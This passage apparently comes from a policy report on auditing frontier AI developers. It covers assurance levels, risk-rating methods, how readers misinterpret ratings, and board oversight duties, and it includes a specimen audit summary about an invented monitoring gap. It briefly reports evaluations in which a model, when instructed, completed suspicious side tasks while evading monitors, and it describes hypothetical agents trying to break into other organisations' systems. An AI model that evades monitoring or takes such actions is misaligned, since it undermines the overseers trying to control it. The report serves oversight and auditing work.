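The evidence is only as reliable as the records. If AI agents can write to the computers that store the logs, the auditor also has to establish that no agent changed an entry. Some controls leave records that prove very little. For example, a signed release form shows that a manager signed it, but not that the manager read the test results.

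### Whether a control works against the threats it was built for

Reasonable assurance is possible if the developer can define the threat narrowly. An auditor could confirm that employees without permission could not download the model's weights by any route on an agreed list, or that a filter blocked at least 95 per cent of a fixed set of requests.

Real attackers are not limited to a fixed set of wordings, so a filter's failure rate on random requests does not show how often a determined attacker will succeed. Suppose one wording in every 10,000 gets past the filter. An auditor who tries 299 random wordings has only about a 3 per cent chance of finding one that works. An attacker can keep searching until one works, then use it every time and post it online.

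The auditor can narrow the claim again, for example by stating that ten experienced testers with 40 hours each failed to obtain a usable answer. This conclusion is firm, but it covers only those testers and that version of the filter. A director would still have to judge whether a real attacker might have more skill or time.

Controls against the model itself are harder to assess, because the auditor needs a realistic example of a model trying to defeat them. Developers usually get one by telling a model to misbehave. Anthropic found that, when instructed to, Claude Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. METR thought that extra training could raise its score further. Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. The evidence is uncertain in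 both directions, so an auditor would struggle to affirm that a monitor is good enough to catch this model. Limited assurance on a carefully defined set of attacks would be more realistic, if the auditor agreed to it at the start.

### Whether the system as a whole is safe

No auditor can currently give reasonable assurance on this claim. There are no agreed criteria for judging it, and the failure rates that would matter for a catastrophe are too low to establish by testing. Nobody has a complete list of threats either, so even if every known control ran and worked, a model might cause harm in a way that none of them covers.

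Tests for misalignment are particularly immature. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls them "still nascent" and explains that they must determine whether a model will misbehave, whereas capability tests need only show what it can do. More access to the developer would solve some of this, but even AAL-4 mainly defends against deception by the company, not by the model.

Limited assurance requires criteria as suitable as those for reasonable assurance, so switching to it does not solve the problem. An expert can still give an overall opinion, as METR did for Claude Opus 4.6, but that is a personal judgement based on mixed evidence.

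For the audits due under the White House accord, this means that an auditor who intended to give reasonable assurance could not accept a contract "to monitor model safety", as the White House put it. The auditor and the company would first have to agree on which controls, threats and dates the opinion covered.

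## How the significance of a finding is rated and where ratings go wrong

An auditor who has established that a control failed must also tell the board how much the failure matters. Internal auditors, accountants, risk managers and security engineers each grade this in their own way, and can give the same failure widely different grades.

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's monitoring missed 15 per cent of its internal agent sessions last quarter, or 6,000 out of 40,000. Staff had forgotten to connect a new group of research computers to the monitoring system, and many of the agents on those computers had internet access. An engineer reads a sample of the computers' logs every Friday and has found no sign of damage. The auditor compared two complete lists of sessions, so nobody doubts the figure, and the auditor only has to decide how serious the finding is.

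### High, medium and low priorities

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets professional standards for auditors who work inside organisations, such as the internal checking teams that the White House accord calls for. Its current standards require auditors to prioritise each finding after considering how likely a risk is and what effect it could have. Ratings used to be optional, but reports must now include a rating, ranking or other sign of significance, according to *The Impact of the New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2025), an article from the New Jersey accountants' society NJCPA.

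The IIA leaves the scale to each organisation. Its non-mandatory guide, the IIA's *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services* (2025), suggests these meanings:

- A high finding exposes the organisation to an unacceptable risk, one that could significantly affect its objectives. Examples are a breach of the law or a serious operational breakdown.
- A medium finding is a moderate risk, or a gap that could become a high risk if nobody fixes it.
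- A low finding is a minor issue or an isolated inefficiency with little effect.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "unacceptable". The guide says the board should agree to the criteria for calling an issue significant. If the developer's board has decided that no agent with internet access may run without monitoring, the finding is rated high. If the board has only asked for "strong oversight", one auditor could choose high because of the internet access and another medium because of the Friday review.

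The guide also encourages auditors to settle differences with management over a rating before they issue the report. This gives managers a chance to correct mistakes, but it also lets the people responsible for the gap argue a high rating down to medium. A board could check whether this had happened by asking for the auditor's first rating as well as the final one.

Internal auditors then combine their findings into an overall rating of the activity, often "satisfactory", "needs improvement" or "unsatisfactory". Each organisation sets its own thresholds for these ratings. The guide suggests that one high finding could be enough for "unsatisfactory", but in its example audit of IT changes, one high and two low findings lead to "needs improvement". Two developers with identical findings could therefore receive different overall ratings even if both auditors followed the rules.

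### Deficiencies and material weaknesses

Accountants who audit financial controls at US listed companies use three classes. The definitions come from the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board:

- A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff, in their normal work, to prevent or detect misstatements in the accounts on time.
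- A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of the people who oversee financial reporting.
- A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement on time.

The auditor must report material weaknesses and significant deficiencies to the board's audit committee in writing, and lesser deficiencies to management. An auditor who finds a material weakness also gives an adverse opinion on the company's controls.

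Taken literally, these definitions might not cover the monitoring gap, because an agent could break into another company's network without making the developer's accounts wrong. North Carolina's state treasurer's office (NC Treasurer) gives the example of a company whose security devices fail to protect its stock. If staff count the stock properly and on time, the accounts will still be right, even though thieves have taken some of it.

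An auditor could adapt the definitions by replacing "material misstatement" with "serious harm by an agent". Much of the PCAOB's reasoning would carry over. Severity depends on what could go wrong, so a lack of incidents so far would not lower the rating. Several small gaps could add up to a material weakness. A second control could make up for a deficient one, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material problem. The Friday review would fail that test because the engineer reads only a sample and might learn of a break-in four days late. With 6,000 sessions exposed, the finding would probably be a material weakness. If the research computers had no outside connections, it might be only a significant deficiency.

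The weak point of the adapted version is the term "reasonable possibility", which the PCAOB allows auditors to judge without naming a percentage or range. Accountants can compare a new problem with many earlier ones at other companies, but nobody has much experience of how often unmonitored AI agents cause serious harm.

A board should also not assume that a short list of findings means there are few problems. Under the PCAOB's rules, auditors don't have to look for problems less severe than a material weakness, and they must not issue a report stating that they noted none.

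### Likelihood-and-impact grids

Many organisations put likelihood on one side of a table and impact on the other, and read the rating from the cell where they meet. This is a risk matrix, or grid. A very simple one could look like this:

| | Loss below $1 billion | Loss of $1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of 10% or more** | Medium | High |
| **Chance below 10%** | Low | Medium |

To use it, the auditor has to decide which loss to consider and over what period. Suppose that each unmonitored session has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a $2 billion loss that the monitor would have prevented. The chance of at least one such loss in the quarter's 6,000 sessions is:

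1 − 0.99999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5.8 per cent

That is below 10 per cent, so the finding is rated medium. If the gap stays open for a year, the number of sessions rises to 24,000 and the chance to about 21 per cent, which raises the rating to high even though nothing about the computers or the agents has changed. An auditor who wanted a milder rating could get one by choosing a shorter period, and readers wouldn't see that choice if the grid didn't state its period.

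### Severity scores for software flaws

Security engineers grade software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a nonprofit organisation of incident response teams, owns the system. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the bands for version 3.0 as low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0.

The base score measures properties of the flaw itself, such as how hard it is to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do to the affected system. Users can then adjust the score for threats, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and for their own environment. If they don't, the calculation assumes the worst case for both, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*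 warns that many security programmes need more context than a base score provides.

The monitoring gap has no CVSS score because it was caused by an oversight by staff, not a software flaw. If a bug had let any agent crash the monitor, an engineer could score the bug. But the base score would be the same whether agents had crashed the monitor in 15 per cent of sessions or in none, so the board could not use even a score of 10 to judge how likely a loss was. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) quotes FIRST's own rule that CVSS measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". It also reports criticism that version 3.1 did not adequately represent threats to health and human safety, which would be a serious omission in a rating for AI.

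The same 15 per cent could therefore reach the board in any of these forms:

| Method | Rating | What the rating depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit priorities | High or medium | What the board has said it will not accept |
| Financial control classes, taken literally | Possibly none | Whether the accounts could be wrong |
| Financial control classes, adapted to harm by agents | Probably a material weakness | Whether serious harm is reasonably possible and another control would catch it in time |
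| Grid with cut-offs at 10% and $1 billion | Medium over a quarter, high over a year | The estimated chance and loss, and the period |
| CVSS | No score | Whether there is a flaw in the software |

### How a grid can reverse the order of risks

A grid can also put two risks in the wrong order when every estimate that goes into it is right. On the grid above, a 9 per cent chance of losing $100 billion rates medium, because the chance is below 10 per cent. An 11 per cent chance of losing $1 billion rates high. Multiplying chance by loss gives the expected loss, or the average loss over many similar cases:

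- 9 per cent of $100 billion is $9 billion.
- 11 per cent of $1 billion is $110 million.

The first expected loss is about 80 times the second, but a board that dealt with high risks first would start with the second. The grid exaggerates the small difference between 9 and 11 per cent and does not reflect the much larger one between $1 billion and $100 billion. The ranking looks worse still if directors also care about the company's survival, because a company that could survive a $1 billion loss might not survive a $100 billion one.

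*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that grids can make errors of this kind. It also found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than 10 per cent. Many pairs get the same rating even though one risk is far larger.

Cox proved that a grid can be worse than guessing when larger losses are less likely, as Eight to Late (2009), a blog on project management, explains. The six invented risks below illustrate this. The cut-offs here are 50 per cent for likelihood and $500 million for loss, and a risk below both rates low.

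| Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $50 million | Medium | $35 million |
| 60% | $150 million | Medium | $90 million |
| 45% | $300 million | Low | $135 million |
| 30% | $450 million | Low | $135 million |
| 20% | $550 million | Medium | $110 million |
| 10% | $650 million | Medium | $65 million |

Both low risks have a larger expected loss than any of the medium ones, so the grid would give the wrong order whenever a medium risk was compared with a low one. Tossing a coin would give the right order about half the time. This is an extreme case, but the pattern is plausible for AI, where minor misbehaviour by agents is likely to be much more common than a catastrophe.

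More categories would help only partly. A third column for losses of $100 billion or more could move the 9 per cent risk up to high, but the same reversal would then occur for a 9 per cent chance of losing $99 billion. If each category spans a factor of ten in both chance and loss, two risks in the same cell can still differ almost 100-fold in expected loss. People may also make little use of the extra categories. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis in which 75 per cent of the answers on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4.

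Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, acknowledges Cox's criticisms but still defends grids as very effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting complex data. He warns that inexperienced or biased users, or people with an agenda, can produce misleading ratings. He is right, but this doesn't explain the misleading ratings in the examples above, where the inputs were exact and nobody was biased.

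Even when data is scarce, putting a risk in a grid cell requires at least a rough idea of its chance and its loss. Someone who has that rough idea can report it directly, and the board can see how rough it is. This weakens another common defence of grids, that they are useful when data is scarce, which *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) mentions before criticising them at length. Cox recommended using grids with caution and explaining the judgements that go into them, rather than banning them. A reasonable compromise for an AI developer's board would be to let staff sort a long list of minor findings with a grid and to require actual estimates for anything that could cause a very large loss.

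### How developers rate their own risk

Frontier developers publish ratings of their own models, and some of these have the same weaknesses as a grid. Anthropic has described the risk from misaligned behaviour by its models in these words:

| Subject | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
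| Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Very low |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Low |

The rating stayed at "very low" even as Anthropic reported that the risk had gone up with Mythos Preview. The Opus 5 system card also describes the risk as higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* points out. A director who read only the words "very low" would have seen no change for months. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also rated Claude Opus 5.5 "low" in September.

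Readers can see the direction of the change but not its size, because "low" could mean twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times. Anthropic does specify the harm, which for Opus 4.6 was sabotage. But in its summary of the Opus 5 assessment, Anthropic gave neither a probability nor a period for "very low", so readers cannot tell whether it means one in a thousand or one in a million, or whether the probability is per year or for as long as people use the model.

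The same rating can also hide different amounts of doubt. The August report rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before, because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests. It also rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "low", but with substantial uncertainty. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, points out both caveats and adds that offensive hacking had no rating of its own, even though it was the largest source of change in the report. The rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. This real finding resembles the invented one about monitoring, and a reader can't tell from the short rating what caused the change.

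Some developers' levels describe what a model can do, not how much risk it poses. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, meaning that it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon, with potentially catastrophic results. But Anthropic calls the risk in this category "low but still not negligible" because it counts on its filters, access controls and other safeguards. A reader who mistook the capability level for a risk rating would think Anthropic rates the risk higher than it does, and one who saw only "low" might not realise how much that rating depends on the safeguards.

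OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophic risks, also has capability levels. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat of that severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition describes the loss more specifically than "catastrophe" does, but the levels still don't give the probability of that loss. They mainly determine when OpenAI needs safeguards. A "High" model with strong safeguards could pose less risk than a weaker model with none.

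Outside checks of these ratings vary. Anthropic's first report on misalignment risk, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), appeared together with the first of METR's reviews. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has a section on external review of Risk Reports. But Risk Reports cover all the company's models and appear less often than system cards, which come out with every major model. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself, and outsiders ran some tests. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group reviews the evidence for a level and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Outside testers may contribute evidence at both companies, but this doesn't mean that an outside body has confirmed the level.

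### Scorecards of company practice

Outside groups also publish grades for AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gives them percentage scores for how well they manage risk. Both rate a company's practices, based largely on what the company has made public.

Scorecard grades can't replace a significance rating. A developer could raise its score by publishing a better policy on whistleblowers while 15 per cent of its agents ran without monitoring. Another developer might lose points for secrecy even though its controls work well. A score of 40 per cent also doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance of an accident. Scorecards are more useful for comparing what companies disclose and promise, a comparison that an audit of one company can't provide.

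### What a rating for AI findings would need

To compare findings, a board needs to know for each one the loss, the period, a range for the probability, and how confident the auditor is in that range. The auditor can still add a label such as "high" or "medium", as long as the board has agreed to the cut-offs.

For the monitoring gap, the auditor could start with the 34,000 sessions that the monitor did cover. Suppose the monitor stopped two serious attempts by agents to break into other organisations' systems in those sessions. If agents on the unconnected computers behave the same way, they would make about 1.4 attempts in a year's 24,000 sessions (24,000 × 2 ÷ 34,000). The auditor then has to judge how often an attempt that nobody stops would cause a loss of at least $1 billion. If the answer is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the chance of such a loss over the year is between about 1 and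 13 per cent. The rating could read:

> We estimate a 1 to 13 per cent chance that an agent in an unmonitored session will cause a loss of at least $1 billion if the gap stays open for the next 12 months. We have low confidence in this range because it depends on two attempts that the monitor stopped on other computers, and on our judgement of how often such an attempt would succeed.

The auditor can be certain that the monitor missed 15 per cent of sessions and still have little idea how much harm the gap could cause. The auditor should therefore report confidence in the finding separately from confidence in the rating.

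This range also crosses the 10 per cent line on the grid, so the finding could be medium or high. To give a single label, the auditor would have to choose between the two without good evidence, and the label would hide the uncertainty. The board might want estimates for more than one size of loss, such as $10 million, $1 billion and $100 billion, because a single threshold treats a loss just above it the same as a ruinous one. For deaths or stolen weapons designs, the auditor should describe the harm directly instead of converting it into dollars.

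The strongest objection to a numerical range is that the numbers would look more scientific than they are. Two attempts are a tiny sample, and agents on research computers may be more capable than the rest. Even if an engineer read all 6,000 missing logs and found no serious attempts, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as about 1 in 2,000, or 12 attempts a year. The PCAOB can reasonably do without percentages because people in its field share an idea of what "reasonably possible" looks like. AI auditors don't have that yet, and a rating of "medium" would rest on the same guesses as the range while giving the board no way to question them.

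When the auditor cannot give even a wide range for the probability, it should say so and report how long the gap lasted, which models were running and what they could reach. The directors can order the computers to be connected to the monitor without an estimate of the probability.

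## Whether grades tell a board how much risk it carries

A director who reads "limited assurance, two high findings" knows that the auditor did a fairly brief check and still found two problems it considers serious. She doesn't know how likely those problems are to cause harm, or how many others the auditor missed.

The number of findings depends on the auditor as well as the company. Suppose a developer has ten serious gaps in its controls. An auditor with a 20 per cent chance of catching each gap will report two on average, while one with an 80 per cent chance will report eight. If the developer switched from the first auditor to the second, a board that only counted findings would think the company had become much more dangerous, even though its controls had not changed. A thorough audit of a company with only two or three gaps could also produce two findings.

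Directors are supposed to avoid this mistake by using the assurance level to judge how much a short list should reassure them. That works only if they know what the level means and adjust their confidence by roughly the right amount.

### Whether readers notice the assurance level

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people read assurance reports on companies' accounts or environmental claims. *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) tested 117 MBA students, standing in for small investors, and 110 experienced auditors. Everyone read the same disclosure, in which an invented electronics company reported beating its water-saving target. Some also read an auditor's report giving limited assurance, and the rest read one giving reasonable assurance. They then rated, from 1 to 11, how sure they were that the disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete,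 and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

| Readers | Confidence with reasonable assurance | Confidence with limited assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |

Both the students and the auditors noticed the assurance level, but it made only about half as much difference to the students. The two groups were about equally confident in the disclosure when it had reasonable assurance, but the students were significantly more confident than the auditors when it had limited assurance.

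Individual answers varied a lot. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student who read the limited-assurance report would be more confident than one who read the reasonable-assurance report about 36 per cent of the time. For auditors, the figure would be about 26 per cent. A board therefore can't assume that each of its directors will react to the assurance level as the average reader did.

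The students also had more help than most readers get. They had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before continuing, and the limited-assurance report warned them that the auditor had done substantially less work. Directors who skim a report could do worse.

However, the auditors' answers are only a benchmark. Nobody knows how often a limited engagement on a water disclosure misses a material error, so the students' level of confidence may have been more accurate than the auditors'. KPMG, which sells assurance, supported the study with a grant.

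Explaining the difference between assurance levels may not be enough for every reader to understand it. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, studied sentences that compare how much evidence and assurance each level involves. At the time, auditors had to include such a comparison only in limited assurance reports. The study found that under that rule, only readers who already knew more about assurance could tell the levels apart.

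A description of the auditor's work may not help much either. *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures* describes an experiment on greenhouse gas reports, which tested whether readers' confidence depended on whether the report included or explicitly ruled out a procedure that is essential for reasonable assurance. It found no significant difference. This casts doubt on the IAASB's reliance on such descriptions to show readers how much a limited engagement covered. It should also concern evaluators such as METR, who give no overall grade and explain the limits of their work in the text.

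An accountant's involvement may also reassure readers when it shouldn't. *Does level of CPA firm assurance affect investing decisions?* (2019) compared financial statements that had no accountant's report with others that had a compilation, a review or an audit. The higher the level, the less risky people thought the investment was. That is partly sensible, because unreliable accounts add to an investor's risk. But people saw less risk with a compilation than with no accountant, even though in a compilation the accountant only helps prepare the statements and gives no assurance.

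### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

Significance ratings have a similar problem because they often express a probability in words. Psychologists have tested such words from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" as one below 10 per cent.

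Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from a university community to read 13 sentences and estimate the probability the IPCC meant in each. One group saw only the probability words, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a range of numbers beside the word in every sentence.

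The answers varied widely. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. The middle answers were:

| Term | IPCC's definition | Median answer without numbers in the sentence | Median answer with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

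Putting numbers in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53 to 41 per cent. The separate table of definitions helped less. Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors could mean. These ranges fitted the definitions 13 per cent of the time without the table and 19 per cent with it. A board that defines "high" in an appendix shouldn't expect every director to apply the definition.

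When the terms appeared without numbers, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. This may overstate the confusion, because the researchers had reworded some sentences as double negatives, such as one saying that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. But a limited assurance conclusion is also a double negative, so readers may confuse its wording in the same way.

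A later study, described in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), found the same pattern in almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Budescu's university, Fordham, reported that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent. Adding numbers doubled the rate at which people read the most extreme terms correctly.

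Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that only 40 per cent of people gave answers that matched the definitions, even when they could see the numbers. Budescu said that some participants may have let their own beliefs about the climate influence their estimates. Similarly, a director who already thinks the company is careful might take a "high" rating less seriously than the auditor intended.

These misreadings can cause undue alarm as well as complacency. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean one in three will overestimate a small risk, and the board might spend money on it that would do more good elsewhere. The same reader would underestimate the chance of a harm that the auditor called "very likely".

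Budescu also reported that definitions closer to everyday usage worked better. In British and Australian samples, about 40 per cent of answers matched them, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's definitions. Such definitions would be less useful for catastrophes, because everyday words don't distinguish between very small probabilities. His other recommendation, to put a numerical range beside the word every time, suits auditors better.

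### How far this evidence applies to directors

No published study appears to have tested how directors of AI developers read audit reports. Most participants in these experiments were students, volunteers or small investors, including the 436 Americans in *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level* (Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues, 2023). Directors usually have more business experience. They can question the auditor in person and ask a lawyer what a phrase means, which could correct many misunderstandings. But they may have hundreds of pages to read before a meeting, and they have reasons to want good news about the company.

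The general patterns are more likely to apply to AI audits than the exact figures are. The climate results held in many countries, and even experienced auditors differed widely in how much confidence they took from the same report. But we can't use a gap of 0.69 points between students and auditors on a question about water to estimate how far a director would overrate a limited assurance report on agent monitoring. Bhaskar and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply where the law requires a report or its assurance. The audits under the White House accord are voluntary, so they at least resemble the experiment in that respect.

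A rating such as "high" probably leaves more room for disagreement than "very likely" does, because two directors could agree on the probability and still picture very different losses. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving directors two versions of a report and asking them to estimate the chance and size of a loss and say what they would do next.

### What directors must do with a warning

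Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Richards, Layton & Finger's *What Is Oversight?* (2019) explains that directors can breach this duty by completely failing to set up a system that reports the company's most important risks to the board, or by setting one up and then failing to monitor it. Stockholders who sue must show bad faith, so poor judgement isn't enough. A court called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

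One of the best-known claims followed a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, in which three people died. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, set out the stockholder's allegations for the Delaware Supreme Court. In 2014 the company had ten positive tests for listeria, but managers didn't tell the board about any of them. Food safety appears only once in that year's board minutes, when an executive told directors that a recent outside audit "went well".

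The court allowed the suit to continue because the alleged facts suggested that the board had made no effort to set up a reporting system. Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had policies, procedures and audits that followed food safety rules. The court rejected this argument because compliance by managers did not show that the board was monitoring safety (Food Safety News, 2019).

"Went well" was in effect a one-line grade. It may have described that audit fairly, but the directors needed to know about the positive tests.

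Boeing's directors faced a similar suit over the two crashes of its 737 Max. In *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed most of the suit to continue. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the court found that the stockholders had sufficiently alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash, in October 2018, and ignored warnings between that crash and the second, five months later. LexPlug's summary of the case adds that managers reported to the board when they chose to and often played down safety problems. The directors accepted their assurances that the plane was safe.

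The Boeing suit settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported, so no court made a final ruling on whether the directors had breached their duty. Even without such a ruling, a suit can be very expensive. *Boeing* (2021), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the suit as one of several recent cases in which the court found that independent directors might be personally liable after a product safety disaster.

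Directors whose board committee regularly receives auditors' reports, as the accord requires, would have a good answer to the kind of complaint made against Blue Bell's directors. But the committee would also find it harder to say later that nobody had warned it. A written finding rated "high" is an obvious warning, and *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) points out that stockholders can demand to see board records. If an agent later caused the harm that the auditor had described, directors who had never discussed the finding would be in a weak position. Directors who had questioned managers and ordered a repair would be much safer, even if the repair failed, because their efforts would make bad faith hard to prove.

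Neither case depended on an auditor's rating, so this is an inference about how courts would treat one. The duty applies only to directors of Delaware companies, and they owe it to the company and its stockholders, not to the public. If an AI agent badly damaged a stranger's computers at little cost to the developer, stockholders would have little reason to sue.

### Why managers might argue a rating down

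If a "high" rating makes a problem hard for directors to ignore, managers have more reason to prevent that rating. They might worry that the board will delay a release, or that the report will end up in court. They could keep the finding off the board's agenda by persuading the auditor to rate it "medium" before the report goes out. There is no public evidence that this has happened at an AI developer. But the IIA's guide does not rule it out, and the allegations about Boeing show what can happen when managers control what a board hears.

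A lower rating might not protect anyone in court. The warnings in the Boeing case were a crash and the news that followed it, which counted as warnings without an auditor's rating. If auditors report that 6,000 agent sessions ran without monitoring, a stockholder's lawyer can quote that finding whatever its rating. The lower rating causes harm earlier, when a busy director uses it to decide which findings to read.

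Auditors can also rate too harshly. An auditor who fears blame for a future accident might rate almost every finding "high", and a board with 30 high findings would struggle to tell which were urgent. An estimated probability and loss beside each rating would help the board prioritize.

### Whether developers act on outside findings

Even a clear warning does little good if the company doesn't act on it. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence of such action for *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them. They classified 211 as adverse, meaning that the finding concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible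 safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

The researchers judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no such response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

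Developers may have acted on some of the 86 per cent of findings counted as having no response. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced a new filter without saying who had prompted it, would count as not responding. Companies can have good reasons for silence, for example if the details would help attackers. Evaluators may also leave out problems that a developer fixed before publication. The true rate of action could therefore be much higher. Outsiders have no way to check, but directors can ask managers for a list of outside findings and what staff did about each one.

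The study also can't show whether a developer is more likely to fix a problem that an evaluator has rated "high", because the researchers sorted the findings by significance themselves. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying repairs and following up, modelled on those used in industries such as food, transport and finance. A board could adopt a simple version by naming someone to fix each problem, setting a deadline, and having the auditor check the repair.

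### A specimen summary for the board

*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits can work only if the underlying evaluations are rigorous and people use the results to make decisions. The specimen below therefore opens with the decision. It uses the invented developer from earlier, whose monitor missed 6,000 of its 40,000 agent sessions.

The summary gives a separate level of assurance for each claim. *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances* (Sheldon, 2016) explains that accountants already issue reports that combine reasonable and limited assurance. The summary also states what the audit left out and who decided to leave it out, because a company can exclude its most important topics from a voluntary audit. Baier and colleagues make this point about sustainability reports.

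The last column, which would not go to the board, shows how much evidence there is that each part would help directors understand the risk or act on it.

| Part | What the summary says | Evidence for this part |
|---|---|---|
| Decision required | The committee must decide today whether agents on the unconnected research computers may keep running. We recommend stopping them until staff connect the computers to the monitor. | Untested on readers. The Delaware cases are a good reason to record a decision. |
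| Scope | We examined two claims by management about July to September: that the monitor covered all internal agent sessions, and that staff answered every alert within an hour. | Untested, but directors can't interpret the conclusions without it. |
| Assurance on coverage | Reasonable assurance. Except for the gap in finding 1, the claim is fairly stated. | Moderate. Students and auditors took similar confidence from this level in one experiment. |
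| Assurance on alerts | Limited assurance. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. We did less work on this claim and could have missed late responses. | Weak. Readers notice this level but may still be too confident, even with an explanation. |
| Finding 1 | High, because the board does not allow agents with internet access to run without monitoring. The monitor missed 6,000 of 40,000 sessions. If the gap stays open for 12 months, we estimate a 1 to 13 per cent chance of a loss of at least $1 billion. We have low confidence in this range. | Moderate for putting numbers beside the word, which helped readers of climate reports. Many still misread the terms. |
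| Finding 2 | High. Teams can start agents on new computers before anyone connects them to the monitor, so the gap could happen again. We cannot estimate how likely this is. | Weak. Without a number, directors may read "high" in very different ways. |
| Changes to ratings | Management asked us to lower finding 2 to medium. We did not. | Untested. It would expose pressure on the auditor. |
| Exclusions | We did not examine whether the monitor recognises dangerous behaviour, or any session after 30 September. Management chose to leave out agents that customers use. | Mixed. Directors need to know this, but readers of greenhouse gas reports gave little weight to a missing procedure. |
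| Follow-up | The head of research computing will connect the computers by 20 October. We will test the connection and report to the committee by 30 October. | Untested at AI developers. The Belfer Center study recommends verification and follow-up. |

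## Whether an auditor stays independent when the developer controls money, access and publication

In the specimen summary, the auditor tells the board that management asked for a lower rating and did not get it. Few auditors could write that sentence if the developer could end their contract, revoke their staff's access or delete the sentence before anyone read it. Because the White House accord does not define independence, each company and its auditor will have to decide how much of that power the developer keeps.

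### Independence of mind and in appearance

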